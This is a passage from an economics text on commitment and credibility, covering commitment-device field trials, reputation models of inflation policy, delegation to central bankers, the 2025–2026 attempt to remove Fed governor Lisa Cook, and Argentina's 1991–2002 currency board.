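The same applies to a company. Suppose a chief executive promises customers that prices will not rise for five years, earns a bonus on the resulting sales, and retires after two. Her successor inherits three more years of the promise but cannot keep it out of resolve, since it was never the successor's own plan. The successor is like someone asked to drink the toxin because a predecessor received the million. The successor may still keep the promise because a contract requires it, or because customers would otherwise stop trusting the company, but those are outside incentives.

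Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, raises the same difficulty about constitutions, asking why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people today. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on constitutional precommitment, answers that people often cannot control whether they are committed. This is plausible for obligations, since a new chief executive inherits the company's debts, but inheriting an obligation does not make her willing to meet it. An organisation that expects its leaders to change can therefore rely less on resolve than a single person can, and has more need of terms that hold regardless of who is in charge.

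### Who signs up for a commitment device?

We would expect people who doubt their resolve to want outside help. Two randomized trials with the Green Bank in the Philippines give some idea of how many accept it and how much it helps them.

To test the locked savings account, Ashraf and colleagues randomly divided clients into three groups. One received a home visit encouraging them to save and was then offered the account. A second received the same visit without the offer, and a control group received no visit. The researchers had already asked everyone to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 27 percent were more impatient in the near choice than in the distant one. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account, but among men the difference was small and could easily have been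 due to chance.

Of the clients who received the offer, 28 percent opened an account. The 81-point rise in average balances across everyone who received the offer came to 411 pesos (about $8) and was significant only at the 10 percent level. Their gain over the group that had only the visit was 288 pesos, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The evidence for the lock itself is stronger on a measure that a few large savers cannot dominate. The offer made clients 6.4 percentage points more likely than the visit alone did to increase their savings by over 20 percent.

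The lock did not require clients to deposit, so half the accounts never grew beyond the opening 100 pesos. Only 2 of the 202 clients arranged automatic transfers. Those who did save seemed happy with the arrangement. By the end of the year, 110 accounts had reached their chosen date, and clients left their savings in 109 of them.

Participants in the smoking trial faced a harder task. The bank's staff approached 2,000 smokers in the street and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, an account whose money they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Others received only a leaflet of advice, or cards with pictures of diseased lungs and similar images, but the cards had no detectable effect. Of those offered the account, 83 people, or 11 percent, signed the contract. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

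Giné and colleagues estimated that the offer increased quitting by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points after twelve months, depending on what they assumed about people who missed the test. Between 9 and 15 percent of the control group had quit by then, so this was an increase of more than a third. This result is the most relevant to resolve because the bank had already returned or forfeited all the money, so the smokers no longer had any at stake. One woman told interviewers that fear of losing her savings had helped her refuse the free cigarettes she was offered at work. She stopped smoking for a year, then went back to about 20 cigarettes a day.

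The contract may explain only part of the effect. An effect of 3.4 percentage points among 781 people is about 27 extra quitters, but only 21 of those who signed passed the twelve-month test, and some of them would have quit anyway. Either the offer also encouraged quitting among smokers who turned it down, which Giné and colleagues consider possible, or chance made the estimate too high.

Smokers can have trouble keeping to their plans and still decline the contract, so the 11 percent doesn't show that such trouble is rare. A naive smoker would decline because he expects to quit without it, and a sophisticated one might decline because he distrusts the bank or, like Strotz's savers, wants to keep his options open. A resolute smoker would also decline, because he really can quit without it. Naivety was probably common, since 55 percent of the control group said they would quit within six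 months but only about one in ten passed the test at that point.

Signing up is also poor evidence of self-knowledge. Of those who signed, 74 percent had predicted they would quit within six months, compared with 48 percent of those who declined, but about two-thirds of the signers failed. *When Commitment Fails* similarly found that the savers who best understood their own impatience were less likely to take up the contract and less likely to default, which suggests that people with only partial insight choose penalties too weak to hold them.

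Take-up does show that some people will accept a restriction that brings them no other reward. How many accept depends heavily on the terms. About 12 percent of smokers signed when the bank sent someone to collect their deposits each week, but only 4 percent when they had to go to a branch. In the trial behind *When Commitment Fails*, 27 percent accepted an account with fixed instalments and 42 percent accepted one that only restricted withdrawals.

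## Reputation as the enforcer

The smokers in the Philippine trial deposited money with a bank and lost it if they failed the test. A central bank that promises low inflation puts down no deposit, but it has to make the same promise again next year to people who remember whether it kept the last one. Barro and Gordon worked out when the fear of losing the public's trust can replace a deposit.

### The price of a year's distrust

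They repeat the inflation model year after year, with no known final year. The policymaker's loss each year is still (*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πe), and the policymaker's **discount factor** from one year to the next is δ. People believe the policymaker's announcement as long as last year's inflation matched their expectations. After a surprise, they spend one year expecting *b*/*a*, the inflation rate under discretion, and the policymaker can then do no better than deliver it. The year after that, they believe the policymaker's announcements again.

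Suppose that *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and δ = 0.9, and that the policymaker has promised zero inflation. The **temptation** to break the promise is 2, as in the one-year model. If the policymaker breaks it, people will expect inflation of 2 next year, and the loss that year will be 2 instead of 0. Discounted to today, the extra loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. This is less than the temptation, so the policymaker would break the promise. People can work this out too, so they never believe the promise, and inflation is 2 every year.

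A promise of zero fails at any discount factor below 1, because the gain and the later loss are the same size and the loss comes later. A slightly weaker promise can succeed. If the policymaker promises 0.2 instead, the temptation drops to 1.62, while the cost of a year's distrust hardly changes, at 1.78. For a promise of π, the two sides are

```
temptation         = (a/2)(b/a − π)²
cost of lost trust = δ(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²]
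```

The lowest inflation the policymaker will stick to makes these equal. Dividing both by (*a*/2)(*b*/*a* − π) leaves *b*/*a* − π = δ(*b*/*a* + π), and therefore

```
lowest sustainable inflation = (b/a)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)
```

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, this is about 0.11 at δ = 0.9 and 0.67 at δ = 0.5. The yearly loss is then about 0.006 and 0.22 respectively, compared with 2 under discretion, so even an impatient policymaker gets most of the benefit of a binding rule.

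A promise can therefore be too ambitious to be enforced. At δ = 0.9, a policymaker that promises zero inflation ends up with 2, while one that promises 0.11 gets 0.11. Kostadinov and Roldán (2020), in *Credibility Dynamics and Disinflation Plans*, reach a similar conclusion about plans that bring inflation down over several years. A plan that leaves the policymaker strongly tempted to deviate later is harder to sustain, because it tends to lose the public's confidence along the way.

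Longer distrust can support a more ambitious promise. If people never trust the policymaker again, breaking a promise of zero leads to a loss of 2 in every later year, with a present value of 2δ/(1 − δ). This loss at least matches the temptation of 2 when δ is 0.5 or higher. *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro, 1986) has the same threshold. The same arithmetic applies to the cases in between.

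| How long distrust lasts | Discount factor needed for a promise of zero | Lowest sustainable inflation at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | No value below 1 is enough | 0.67 |
| Two years | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Three years | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| For ever | 0.50 | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the second and third years, so people don't need to hold a grudge for ever.

The "year" in this model is the time the policymaker can benefit from a surprise before people react, so slow reactions weaken a promise in the same way as impatience. If wage contracts last three years and distrust lasts for one contract period, the discount factor is 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the lowest sustainable inflation rises from 0.11 to 0.31.

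### A bigger prize or a shorter future

Now suppose a war or a recession doubles the benefit of surprise inflation for one year, so that *b* is 4 instead of 2. If people expect zero inflation, the temptation rises to 8, because it grows with the square of *b*. The loss from distrust doesn't rise, because it depends on later years, when *b* is back to normal. A year of distrust means a loss of 1.8, so the policymaker breaks the promise. Permanent distrust means a loss of 18, which is enough to make the policymaker keep it. But if *b* jumps to 7, the temptation is 24.5, and the policymaker breaks the promise even if the distrust would be permanent.

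One remedy is a **contingent rule** that permits more inflation in such years. Suppose that *b* is 3 in emergencies and 1 in calm years, that each is equally likely, and that the policymaker learns which it is only after people have formed their expectations. Under a fixed promise of 0.11, the temptation in an emergency would be 4.2, far more than the policymaker would lose from a year of distrust. Barro and Gordon's best enforceable rule sets inflation at 1.1 in emergencies and −0.9 in calm years, which makes the temptation 1.8 in both. Falling prices in calm years are painful because people expected a slight rise, but they keep expected inflation near 0.1. Without them, people would expect the emergency inflation, and it would no longer surprise anyone.

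Losing trust matters less to an agent with a shorter future. If a central bank governor has a 30 percent chance of losing office each year and doesn't care what happens afterwards, her discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.63, and the lowest inflation she can sustain rises to 0.45. Grossman's *A Generic Model of Monetary Policy, Inflation, and Reputation* also finds that reputation depends critically on the ruler's chances of survival and on how people remember past policy.

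A known last year in office weakens reputation more. Nobody can punish the governor after that year, so she will choose inflation of 2 in it whatever she has done before. She therefore has no trust to protect in the year before and will choose 2 then as well, and the same argument applies to each earlier year of her term. By this reasoning, reputation has no effect even if she serves for twenty years.

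Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, shows that this conclusion is fragile. Suppose the governor gives a weight of only 0.1 to the loss in the year after she leaves, and that her successor will deliver inflation of about 0.11 if trust is intact. In the numerical example, she can then sustain inflation of 1.37 in her last year. That gives her something to lose in the year before, when she can sustain 0.62. She can sustain 0.20 one year earlier, and about 0.11 before that. A little concern for what happens after she leaves is therefore enough to keep inflation low for most of a long term, but not in its final years.

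### Imitating someone who keeps her word

So far, we have assumed that people know exactly what the policymaker wants, and that trusting her means only expecting her to keep this year's promise. *Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1984) instead uses David Kreps and Robert Wilson's theory of reputation to model trust as a belief about what kind of policymaker is in office. An opportunistic policymaker then has a reason to keep her promises even if everyone knows when her term will end.

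In Barro's version, some governors are committed and always deliver zero inflation. The others are opportunists, who have the same goals but are not bound. People can tell them apart only by results, and a single year of high inflation exposes an opportunist for good. Suppose people think there is a 5 percent chance that the new governor is committed, and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. Barro calculates that an opportunist will keep inflation at zero until four years before her last year in office. From then on she decides at random whether to inflate, and his formulas give the following odds as long as she has not yet inflated.

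| Years before the last | Belief that the governor is committed | Chance that an opportunist delivers zero inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 53% |
| 3 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 17% | 46% |
| 1 | 30% | 35% |
| 0 | 55% | 0% |

Only about 4 percent of opportunists get as far as the last year with their reputation intact, and those all inflate then.

An opportunistic central banker has to choose at random whether to inflate, because no fixed plan would work. If people were sure that every opportunist would inflate this year, they would take a year of zero inflation as proof that the governor was committed. An opportunist would then do better to wait and surprise them next year. If they were sure that no opportunist would inflate this year, they would learn nothing from zero inflation. They would be just as suspicious next year, when the danger was greater, so an opportunist would do better to inflate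 now. Rogoff shows that governors don't need to randomize if they differ by degrees in how much they lose by breaking a promise. Each governor then either breaks it on a definite date or never does, and only the public has to think in probabilities.

In the model, opportunists and committed governors behave identically until the final stretch, so fifteen years of zero inflation would leave the belief at 5 percent. A good record becomes informative only once opportunists have started to break their promises.

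Committed governors also do badly. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, people expect inflation of 0.9 throughout the final stretch, because their growing belief that the governor is committed is offset by the growing risk of inflation if she is not. A committed governor who keeps inflation at zero therefore causes an unexpected slump every year, with a loss of 1.8, almost as bad as the 2 under discretion. Barro found it puzzling that her record of zero inflation does not lower expectations. Backus and Driffill use the same kind of doubt about commitment to explain why attempts to reduce inflation can cause a recession even when all prices are free to adjust.

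These results depend on what people believe at the start, and Rogoff points out that the theory does not explain where such beliefs come from. The results also depend on why the honest governor is honest. Barro's honest governor is bound to zero inflation, so an opportunist can copy her exactly. A governor who instead dislikes inflation more than others do can push it below zero for a while, which an opportunist may find too painful to copy. Rogoff credits this point to the economist John Vickers. Rogoff trusts the predictions about the final years least, because one governor's behaviour probably affects what people expect of the next.

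Stokey considers governments that change so unpredictably that people can't predict from past records who will be in charge next. In her example, households can invest at a return of 20 percent. A short-sighted government pays for all its spending by taxing the investments, at an average rate of 33 percent. A far-sighted one has to offset this by taxing investment less and wages more, or nobody will invest. A reputation for the office is hard to maintain if each holder has to make up for the others' behaviour. When the chance of a short-sighted government is above about 40 percent, everyone does better under a fixed cap on the investment tax, even though the cap stops far-sighted governments from adjusting the tax to circumstances.

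### When people cannot see what was done

A central bank doesn't control inflation exactly, and people may not know whether high inflation was deliberate. Suppose the bank aims for zero inflation, but chance moves the result up or down with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If people withdraw their trust whenever inflation exceeds 2 percent, they will punish an honest bank in 2.3 percent of years. If the bank secretly aims for 1 percent inflation, they will catch it in 16 percent of years. Raising the threshold to 3 percent reduces false alarms to about 0.1 percent of years, but it also reduces the chance of catching the cheating bank to 2.3 percent a year.

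Rogoff describes a model by the economist Matthew Canzoneri in which the bank never cheats, and everyone knows it. People must still withdraw their trust after a bad enough year, because otherwise the bank would have no reason to keep its word. This changes the argument for long punishments. They do no harm if nobody ever suffers them, but in this model honest banks sometimes do.

In *The Advantage of Transparent Instruments of Monetary Policy* (Atkeson and Kehoe, 2001), a central bank can avoid false alarms by choosing a policy that people can check. It can set the growth of the money supply or the rate at which its currency loses value against a foreign one. People can look up the exchange rate every day, but they have to infer the bank's choice of money growth from inflation, which also depends on domestic shocks. However, fixing the exchange rate's path ties domestic inflation to foreign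 inflation, which may be less steady.

Stokey calls the two qualities observability and tightness, meaning how closely the instrument is linked to the inflation the bank cares about. If the bank could bind itself, only tightness would matter, and it would choose the instrument with the smaller shocks. If it has to rely on reputation, it should choose the exchange rate whenever

```
variance of foreign shocks − variance of domestic shocks
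        <  expected cost of false alarms per period
```

For example, suppose the variance of inflation is 1.5 with the exchange rate and 1 with money growth. If false alarms add a loss of 0.6 per period under money growth, the exchange rate is better, even though inflation will vary more from year to year. If they add only 0.4, money growth is better. The loss from false alarms rises with the benefit of surprise inflation, so a bank that is more tempted to surprise people has more reason to choose the exchange rate, which they can observe.

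Atkeson and Kehoe find that the exchange rate is the better instrument even when the shocks are equally large. Unless the government is patient enough for either instrument to work perfectly, the exchange rate still has an advantage if people learn the true money growth one period late, because a delay also weakens the response to cheating. Under the best money-growth policy, inflation stays low on average until an unlucky shock pushes it past a threshold. The economy then switches to high average inflation, and in their model it switches back only after inflation passes a second, higher threshold.

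The result is even harsher in Stokey's version, where the best arrangement under normally distributed shocks is to punish very rarely but permanently. She finds this implausible, since a country would eventually appoint a new central banker or replace the institution. If trust has to return sooner, people must withdraw it more often to keep the bank to its commitment, which strengthens the case for the exchange rate.

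In *On the Optimal Choice of a Monetary Policy Instrument*, Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe (2007) also consider interest rates. These are as easy to see as exchange rates, and a central bank can link them more closely to inflation. They argue that this fits what countries do. Rich countries mostly use interest rates, while poorer ones, whose financial markets often work too poorly for this, tend to use exchange rates. The pattern is suggestive, but countries also choose exchange-rate policies for other reasons, such as trade. Stokey expects an easily checked policy to help most when a bank is still trying to establish a reputation.

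### Who decides to stop trusting?

The formula gives the lowest sustainable inflation, but higher rates can also be sustained. At δ = 0.9 and with one year of distrust, a promise of 0.11 will hold, but so will a promise of 1 or 1.5. People could also expect 2 every year and be right every time. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by acting differently if nobody else does. Barro and Gordon select the best one by letting the policymaker announce it at the start. Rogoff objects that a policymaker would want people to believe such an announcement whether or not it was sincere, so they have little reason to listen unless something concrete backs it. In his view, these models replace the problem of getting the government to cooperate with that of getting millions of people to expect the same thing.

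He also finds it implausible that a tiny breach would damage trust as much as a huge one, as it does in Barro and Gordon's model. If expectations rose gradually with the size of the surprise, many of these equilibria might disappear, possibly including good ones. He concludes that it is too early to treat reputation as a reason to do without legal limits on monetary policy.

Stokey is less worried about the number of equilibria, because many of them differ only in what happens after a breach, which is rare, and involve the same good behaviour the rest of the time. This is a fair answer for a country where people already trust the central bank. Where they don't, she accepts that theory does little to explain how a reputation begins, and suggests that leadership may be the ability to persuade people to expect good behaviour.

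Even if people agree on when to withdraw their trust, they may not want to go through with it. In this model, the policymaker's loss is also the public's loss, so everyone loses 2 from a year of distrust. After a breach, both sides would be better off forgetting it and starting again. But if the policymaker expects immediate forgiveness, the threat of distrust no longer deters it, and Barro and Gordon note that inflation would then return to its discretionary rate.

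The punishment holds here because nobody decides to impose it. Each worker and firm is only trying to guess next year's inflation. A worker who forgives the bank and signs a contract based on zero inflation, while everyone else expects 2 percent, will lose 2 percent of her real wage. By contrast, if a supplier breaks a promise about prices to a single large customer, and the customer would lose money by going elsewhere, the two can agree to carry on as before. The supplier may have counted on this when it raised the price.

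## Giving the decision or the penalty to someone else

A supplier and its customer can agree to overlook a broken promise because nobody else has a say. A government that doubts its own promises about inflation can bring in someone else. It can hand the decision to a central banker with different priorities, or appoint one who shares its priorities and penalize the banker for inflation.

### A banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

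Rogoff proposed the first arrangement in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). In the inflation model, discretion leads to inflation of *b*/*a*, where *a* is the weight placed on the harm from inflation. When the public's *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, inflation is 2. If the government appoints a banker whose own *a* is 4 and leaves him free to do what he thinks best, he sets inflation at 2/4, or 0.5. People know his views and expect 0.5, so the public's loss falls from 2 to about 0.13.

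Rogoff showed that the best banker should still give some weight to output, even though this arithmetic favors one who cares only about inflation. The reason is that a central bank also has to deal with shocks that come after workers and firms have agreed on wages. Suppose a shock is equally likely to lower output by 1 unit or raise it by 1 unit. The bank sees the shock and can offset any part of it by making inflation higher or lower than people expected. The public wants zero inflation and output 1 unit above normal, and its loss is the sum of the squared deviations from those two targets. Each banker below multiplies the inflation term by his own weight.

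| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Extra inflation after a bad shock | Fall in output after a bad shock | Public's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, like the public | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(The last column leaves out a constant loss of 1, which no banker can avoid because output averages its normal level under all of them.)

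The banker with a weight of 3 does best of these because he removes most of the unwanted inflation and still cushions a quarter of each shock. The third banker delivers zero inflation but lets every shock hit output in full. Rogoff showed that, in general, the ideal banker dislikes inflation more than the public does, but not infinitely more. The larger the shocks, the closer his views should be to the public's.

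### A penalty that rises with inflation

Carl Walsh showed in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) that a government can, in principle, avoid this trade-off. It keeps a banker who shares the public's priorities and charges him *t* for each unit of inflation. In the basic model, his loss becomes

```
L = (a/2)π² − b(π − πe) + tπ
```

Raising inflation slightly now costs him *a*π + *t* per unit and still brings a benefit of *b*. He stops where the two are equal, which gives

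```
π = (b − t)/a
```

If *t* = *b*, inflation is zero whatever people expected. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the right charge is 2 per unit.

A constant charge is enough because the benefit of one more unit of surprise inflation is always *b* in this model. The charge also doesn't change how the banker responds to shocks. In the example with shocks, the right charge happens to be 2 per unit again. Average inflation falls from 1 to 0, and the banker still adds 0.5 after a bad shock and subtracts 0.5 after a good one. The public's expected loss is 0.5, which is lower than under any banker in the table and the same as under the best **contingent rule**. The banker pays 1 after a bad shock and collects 1 after a good one, so the contract costs him nothing on average.

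The charge has to match the temptation, though. If a war raises *b* from 2 to 6 in the basic model and nobody changes the contract, the banker will choose inflation of 4, while Rogoff's banker with a weight of 4 would choose 1.5. The penalty is therefore better when the government knows how strong the temptation will be, and the conservative banker is safer when the government's estimate might be badly wrong.

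New Zealand came closest to trying Walsh's idea. Under a 1989 law, the governor of its central bank agreed on an inflation target with the finance minister, at first 0 to 2 percent, and the government could dismiss him for inadequate performance. Inflation rose above 2 percent in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, kept his job, and at the end of 1996 a new government widened the range to 0 to 3 percent. There may have been good reasons for both decisions, but both were up to the government, so the penalty depended on its willingness to impose it.

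### Who can dismiss the banker?

In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum turned this into a general objection that delegation merely moves the problem. Rogoff's government has to keep its promise to leave the banker in place, and Walsh's has to keep its promise to collect the penalty. Either government has the same reason to break its promise as the banker had for creating inflation.

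Suppose people trust Walsh's contract and sign wage agreements based on zero inflation. If the minister then waives the penalty, the banker will choose inflation of 2. The minister now faces the original temptation, and people who foresee the waiver will never expect zero inflation.

British monetary history has a long run of such waivers. Fischer describes how the Bank Act of 1844 strictly limited the notes the Bank of England could issue without gold backing. In several later crises the Bank lent freely and broke the limit, and Parliament typically indemnified it afterwards. The lending may well have prevented worse panics, but commercial bankers who had watched Parliament forgive one breach had little reason to expect the limit to hold in the next crisis.

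Moving the problem can still make it smaller, because replacing a central banker takes time. Surprise inflation benefits a government only if it arrives before people can rewrite their contracts. A central banker can cut interest rates in an afternoon, but a government that first has to dismiss the banker, win in court and get a successor confirmed may need a year or more. Workers and firms will see the change coming and agree to higher wages, so the inflation will no longer be a surprise. If replacing the banker takes longer than wage contracts last, a government that only wants a surprise gains nothing by trying. This defence is weaker against a government that wants low interest rates for another reason, such as reducing the cost of its own debt.

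### Cancelling a promise after it has worked

The waived penalty is an example of what contract theorists call renegotiation. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed the standard case in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (1990). To motivate a manager to work hard, an owner promises him a bonus of, say, $100,000 if a product succeeds. Once he has done the work, the product has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, and the bonus only exposes him to risk. He would swap it for a guaranteed $45,000, which would save the owner $5,000 on average. Both gain from the swap, so neither will object. But a manager who can count on getting $45,000 anyway has no reason to work hard.

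One way to protect a promise is to give someone outside the deal a right to object. American contract law does this for third-party beneficiaries, people whom a contract between two others is meant to benefit. The two parties can usually cancel the promise at first, but not after the beneficiary has reasonably relied on it to their detriment. Bondholders have a stronger right. Since 1939, US law has generally barred a company with publicly issued bonds from cutting what it owes a holder without that holder's consent. A company with thousands of bondholders can hardly persuade them all, so the promise is firm. But this also makes it hard to reduce a failing company's debts outside bankruptcy, even when most of its creditors would agree.

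A supermajority requirement works in a similar way, by increasing the number of people who have to agree. The European Central Bank's independence rests on a treaty, and all 27 members of the European Union would have to ratify a change to it. The third protection is delay. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, with one term expiring every two years. A president who relied on expiring terms alone would need about eight years to appoint a majority, but governors often leave early, which shortens the wait.

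All of these arrangements protect bad promises as firmly as good ones. Fischer thinks it is worthwhile to insulate a central bank from political pressure, but acknowledges that this conflicts with a general preference for democratic decisions. A government can reduce the conflict by keeping the power to override its central banker if it accepts a stated penalty, which amounts to an **escape clause**. A company that lets a board or a trust veto its decisions also has to decide who can replace the board members or trustees.

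### Do independent central banks deliver lower inflation?

The best-known evidence comes from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993) scored 16 rich countries on how free their central banks were from political control and compared the scores with economic results from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8 percent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent.

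Alesina and Summers found no relationship between central bank independence and growth or unemployment, or how much they fluctuated. This favors independence but does not fit easily with Rogoff's model, in which a conservative central banker lowers inflation but makes output fluctuate more. Perhaps independent banks also prevent the booms that politicians arrange before elections, and the two effects roughly cancel.

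A comparison of 16 countries cannot show that central bank independence caused the low inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have insisted on stable prices under any law. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that the real cause was a financial industry that disliked inflation and was politically strong enough to protect a central bank that fought it. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron, in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), found that independence explained little once they controlled for factors such as openness to trade.

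Independence is also difficult to measure, because the law may not match practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) coded central bank laws in 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the governor changed was a better guide to inflation. Argentina had the highest turnover in the sample, at nearly one governor a year. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) used a newer index covering 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation.

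*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008) bears most directly on McCallum's objection. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues studied what happened to inflation after countries made their central banks more independent. They expected little effect where nothing restrains the government, since it can ignore the new law, and little where strong restraints already keep policy sound. Inflation fell most in countries where the government was moderately restrained. Reforms are not random, so some of the fall may reflect whatever persuaded a country to reform. Still, we would expect this pattern if delegation works only when something else stops the government from taking the decision back.

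### The attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor

The United States has been testing this kind of commitment since August 2025. Chief Justice John Roberts gives the background in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless, and it decided it had to "tie its own hands" by giving the power to create money to a separate bank. But later politicians could end such an arrangement. Congress let the charter of one successor bank expire in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension for the next in 1832. The current central bank, the Federal Reserve, dates from 1913. By law the president may remove its governors only "for cause", and for 111 years no president tried to remove one.

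On August 20, 2025, a federal housing official published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. Five days later, President Donald Trump announced that he had fired her. Cook, whose term runs until 2038, denies the charge and has sued. She says Trump wants to force the Fed to lower interest rates. Trump also threatened to remove the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, before his term ended.

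On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Cook could stay in office while her case continued. Trump's lawyers had argued that the president alone decides what counts as cause, and that a court could at most award back pay later. Roberts answered that this would leave governors with hardly more protection than at-will employees. The majority held that courts can review a removal, that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, and that a governor must first have notice of the charges and a chance to respond. It also explained that a weak standard would do harm even if the president never used it, because a governor would know that any past misstep could become a pretext for firing her, which would affect her votes.

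The ruling gives Cook judicial review and delays her removal, but it doesn't settle whether Trump has cause, and a footnote leaves him free to try again. The exception is also narrow. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains, the Court struck down similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission on the same day, and the Fed is so far the only agency exempt from that rule. Congress could strengthen the governors' protection by listing the permissible causes for removal, or abolish it.

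In October 2026 Trump tried again, appointing a committee to investigate Cook and report to him on whether there was cause to fire her, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. All three members are his appointees, including his chief economic adviser. Both sides then asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold, as Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported. On November 17, Cook's lawyer said she would not take part in what he called an unfair hearing with a predetermined result, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The White House has set the hearing for December 14, and officials have threatened to go ahead without her. In early December she was still a governor, and no court had issued a final ruling on what counts as cause.

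Trump wanted lower interest rates, and his choice as chair, Kevin Warsh, took over in May 2026, but the Fed raised rates in September. When it left them unchanged in October, Cook was one of two officials who voted against the decision. She wanted another increase because inflation had been above the 2 percent target for more than five and a half years, according to The Korea Times' *Fed's Cook says rate hikes needed to lower high inflation* (2026). On December 3, Trump was still calling for lower rates, though investors expected the Fed to raise them again the following week. One appointee cannot easily change the decisions of a committee whose other members the president did not choose, which is a reason to delegate to a committee rather than to a single conservative banker.

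*Jawboning the Fed* (2026) measures daily public political pressure on the Fed across eight administrations, from Ronald Reagan's last years to Trump's second term. Inflation expectations, as inferred from market prices, did not respond to this pressure. This may be because investors trust the Fed to resist, or because they have learned to ignore talk. In the second case, we can infer little from the result about how they would react if a president took control of the board.

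Political pressure has different effects when the central bank gives in to it. Thomas Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) uses archival records of presidents' contacts with Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, and identifies the effect of pressure from Richard Nixon's effort to make the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, loosen policy before the 1972 election. Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raised prices by 7 percent or more. It also raised expectations of inflation, but did not raise output. The estimate depends heavily on one president and one chair. It is compatible with the result from the daily measure of public pressure, because Burns gave way, while most of the pressure in that measure probably changed no decision.

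### Argentina ties the peso to the dollar

Argentina went further than appointing an independent banker and left its central bank with almost nothing to decide. Prices had risen by more than 1,300 percent during 1990. A law that took effect on April 1, 1991, required the central bank to exchange local currency for dollars at a fixed rate, soon expressed as one peso to the dollar, and to back the money it issued with reserves. This is roughly what economists call a currency board. Only Congress could change the rate. Inflation fell to 84 percent during 1991 and to about 4 percent during 1994, and the economy grew quickly for most of the decade.

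People relied on the promise. By the end of the decade, most bank deposits and loans were in dollars, including loans to families and firms that earned pesos. Devaluation would ruin many of these borrowers, so the penalty for breaking the promise grew every year without new legislation.

Keeping the promise then became more painful as well. A recession began in 1998, and in January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, let its currency fall. Argentina could neither devalue nor print money to stimulate the economy, so the economy had to adjust through lower wages and prices, which was slow and painful. Unemployment rose from about 12 percent in October 1998 to 18 percent three years later.

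The government loosened the arrangement before abandoning it. In April 2001 it removed the president of the central bank, Pedro Pou, officially for failing to police money laundering, after he had clashed with the economy minister, Domingo Cavallo. In June, Congress voted to tie the peso partly to the euro at a later date. That summer it also passed a law declaring bank deposits untouchable, but depositors kept withdrawing money. On December 1 the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Riots followed, and President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on December 20. His successor stopped payments on much of the public debt, and on January 6, 2002, Congress repealed the one-to-one rate.

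How far the currency law itself was to blame is disputed. The International Monetary Fund's evaluation office, in *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004), put much weight on governments that borrowed too much for a country with a fixed exchange rate. On that view, the law bound the central bank but left the treasury free to undermine it. Either way, the government put off breaking the promise because doing so would be so damaging, and broke it only when keeping it had become even more damaging. In 2002, output fell by 11 percent and prices rose by 41 percent.

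Depositors were the third parties who had relied on the promise. They had contracts in dollars and a recent law to protect them, but the legislature that passed the law could also override it. The government converted their dollars into pesos at 1.40 to the dollar, with a later adjustment for inflation. By the end of June, a dollar cost almost 4 pesos.

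## Choosing the condition and the escape clause

Argentina's currency law made no provision for a long recession or a devaluation in Brazil. Nobody can write a law that lists every such event in advance and sets the exchange rate for each. In theory, such a fully contingent rule would be the best kind, because it would allow every response a sensible government would want without leaving it free to give in to temptation.

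*Monetary Policy Strategies* (Flood and Isard, 1988) explains that central banks can write rules for shocks they have met many times, but that this is harder for wars, market panics and jumps in commodity prices, which are rare and differ each time. Before the stock market crash of October 1987, economists broadly agreed on how a central bank should respond to a crash, but they could not say with confidence how much of the emergency money to leave in the system once share prices had settled. A bank could keep revising its rule as it learned, but then outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was following the rule or rewriting it to suit itself.

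A simple rule is easy to check but sometimes badly wrong. Discretion lets a central bank adapt to circumstances, but people don't believe the promises it makes. Flood and Isard propose combining the two by having the bank follow a simple rule in normal times and override it in abnormal ones.

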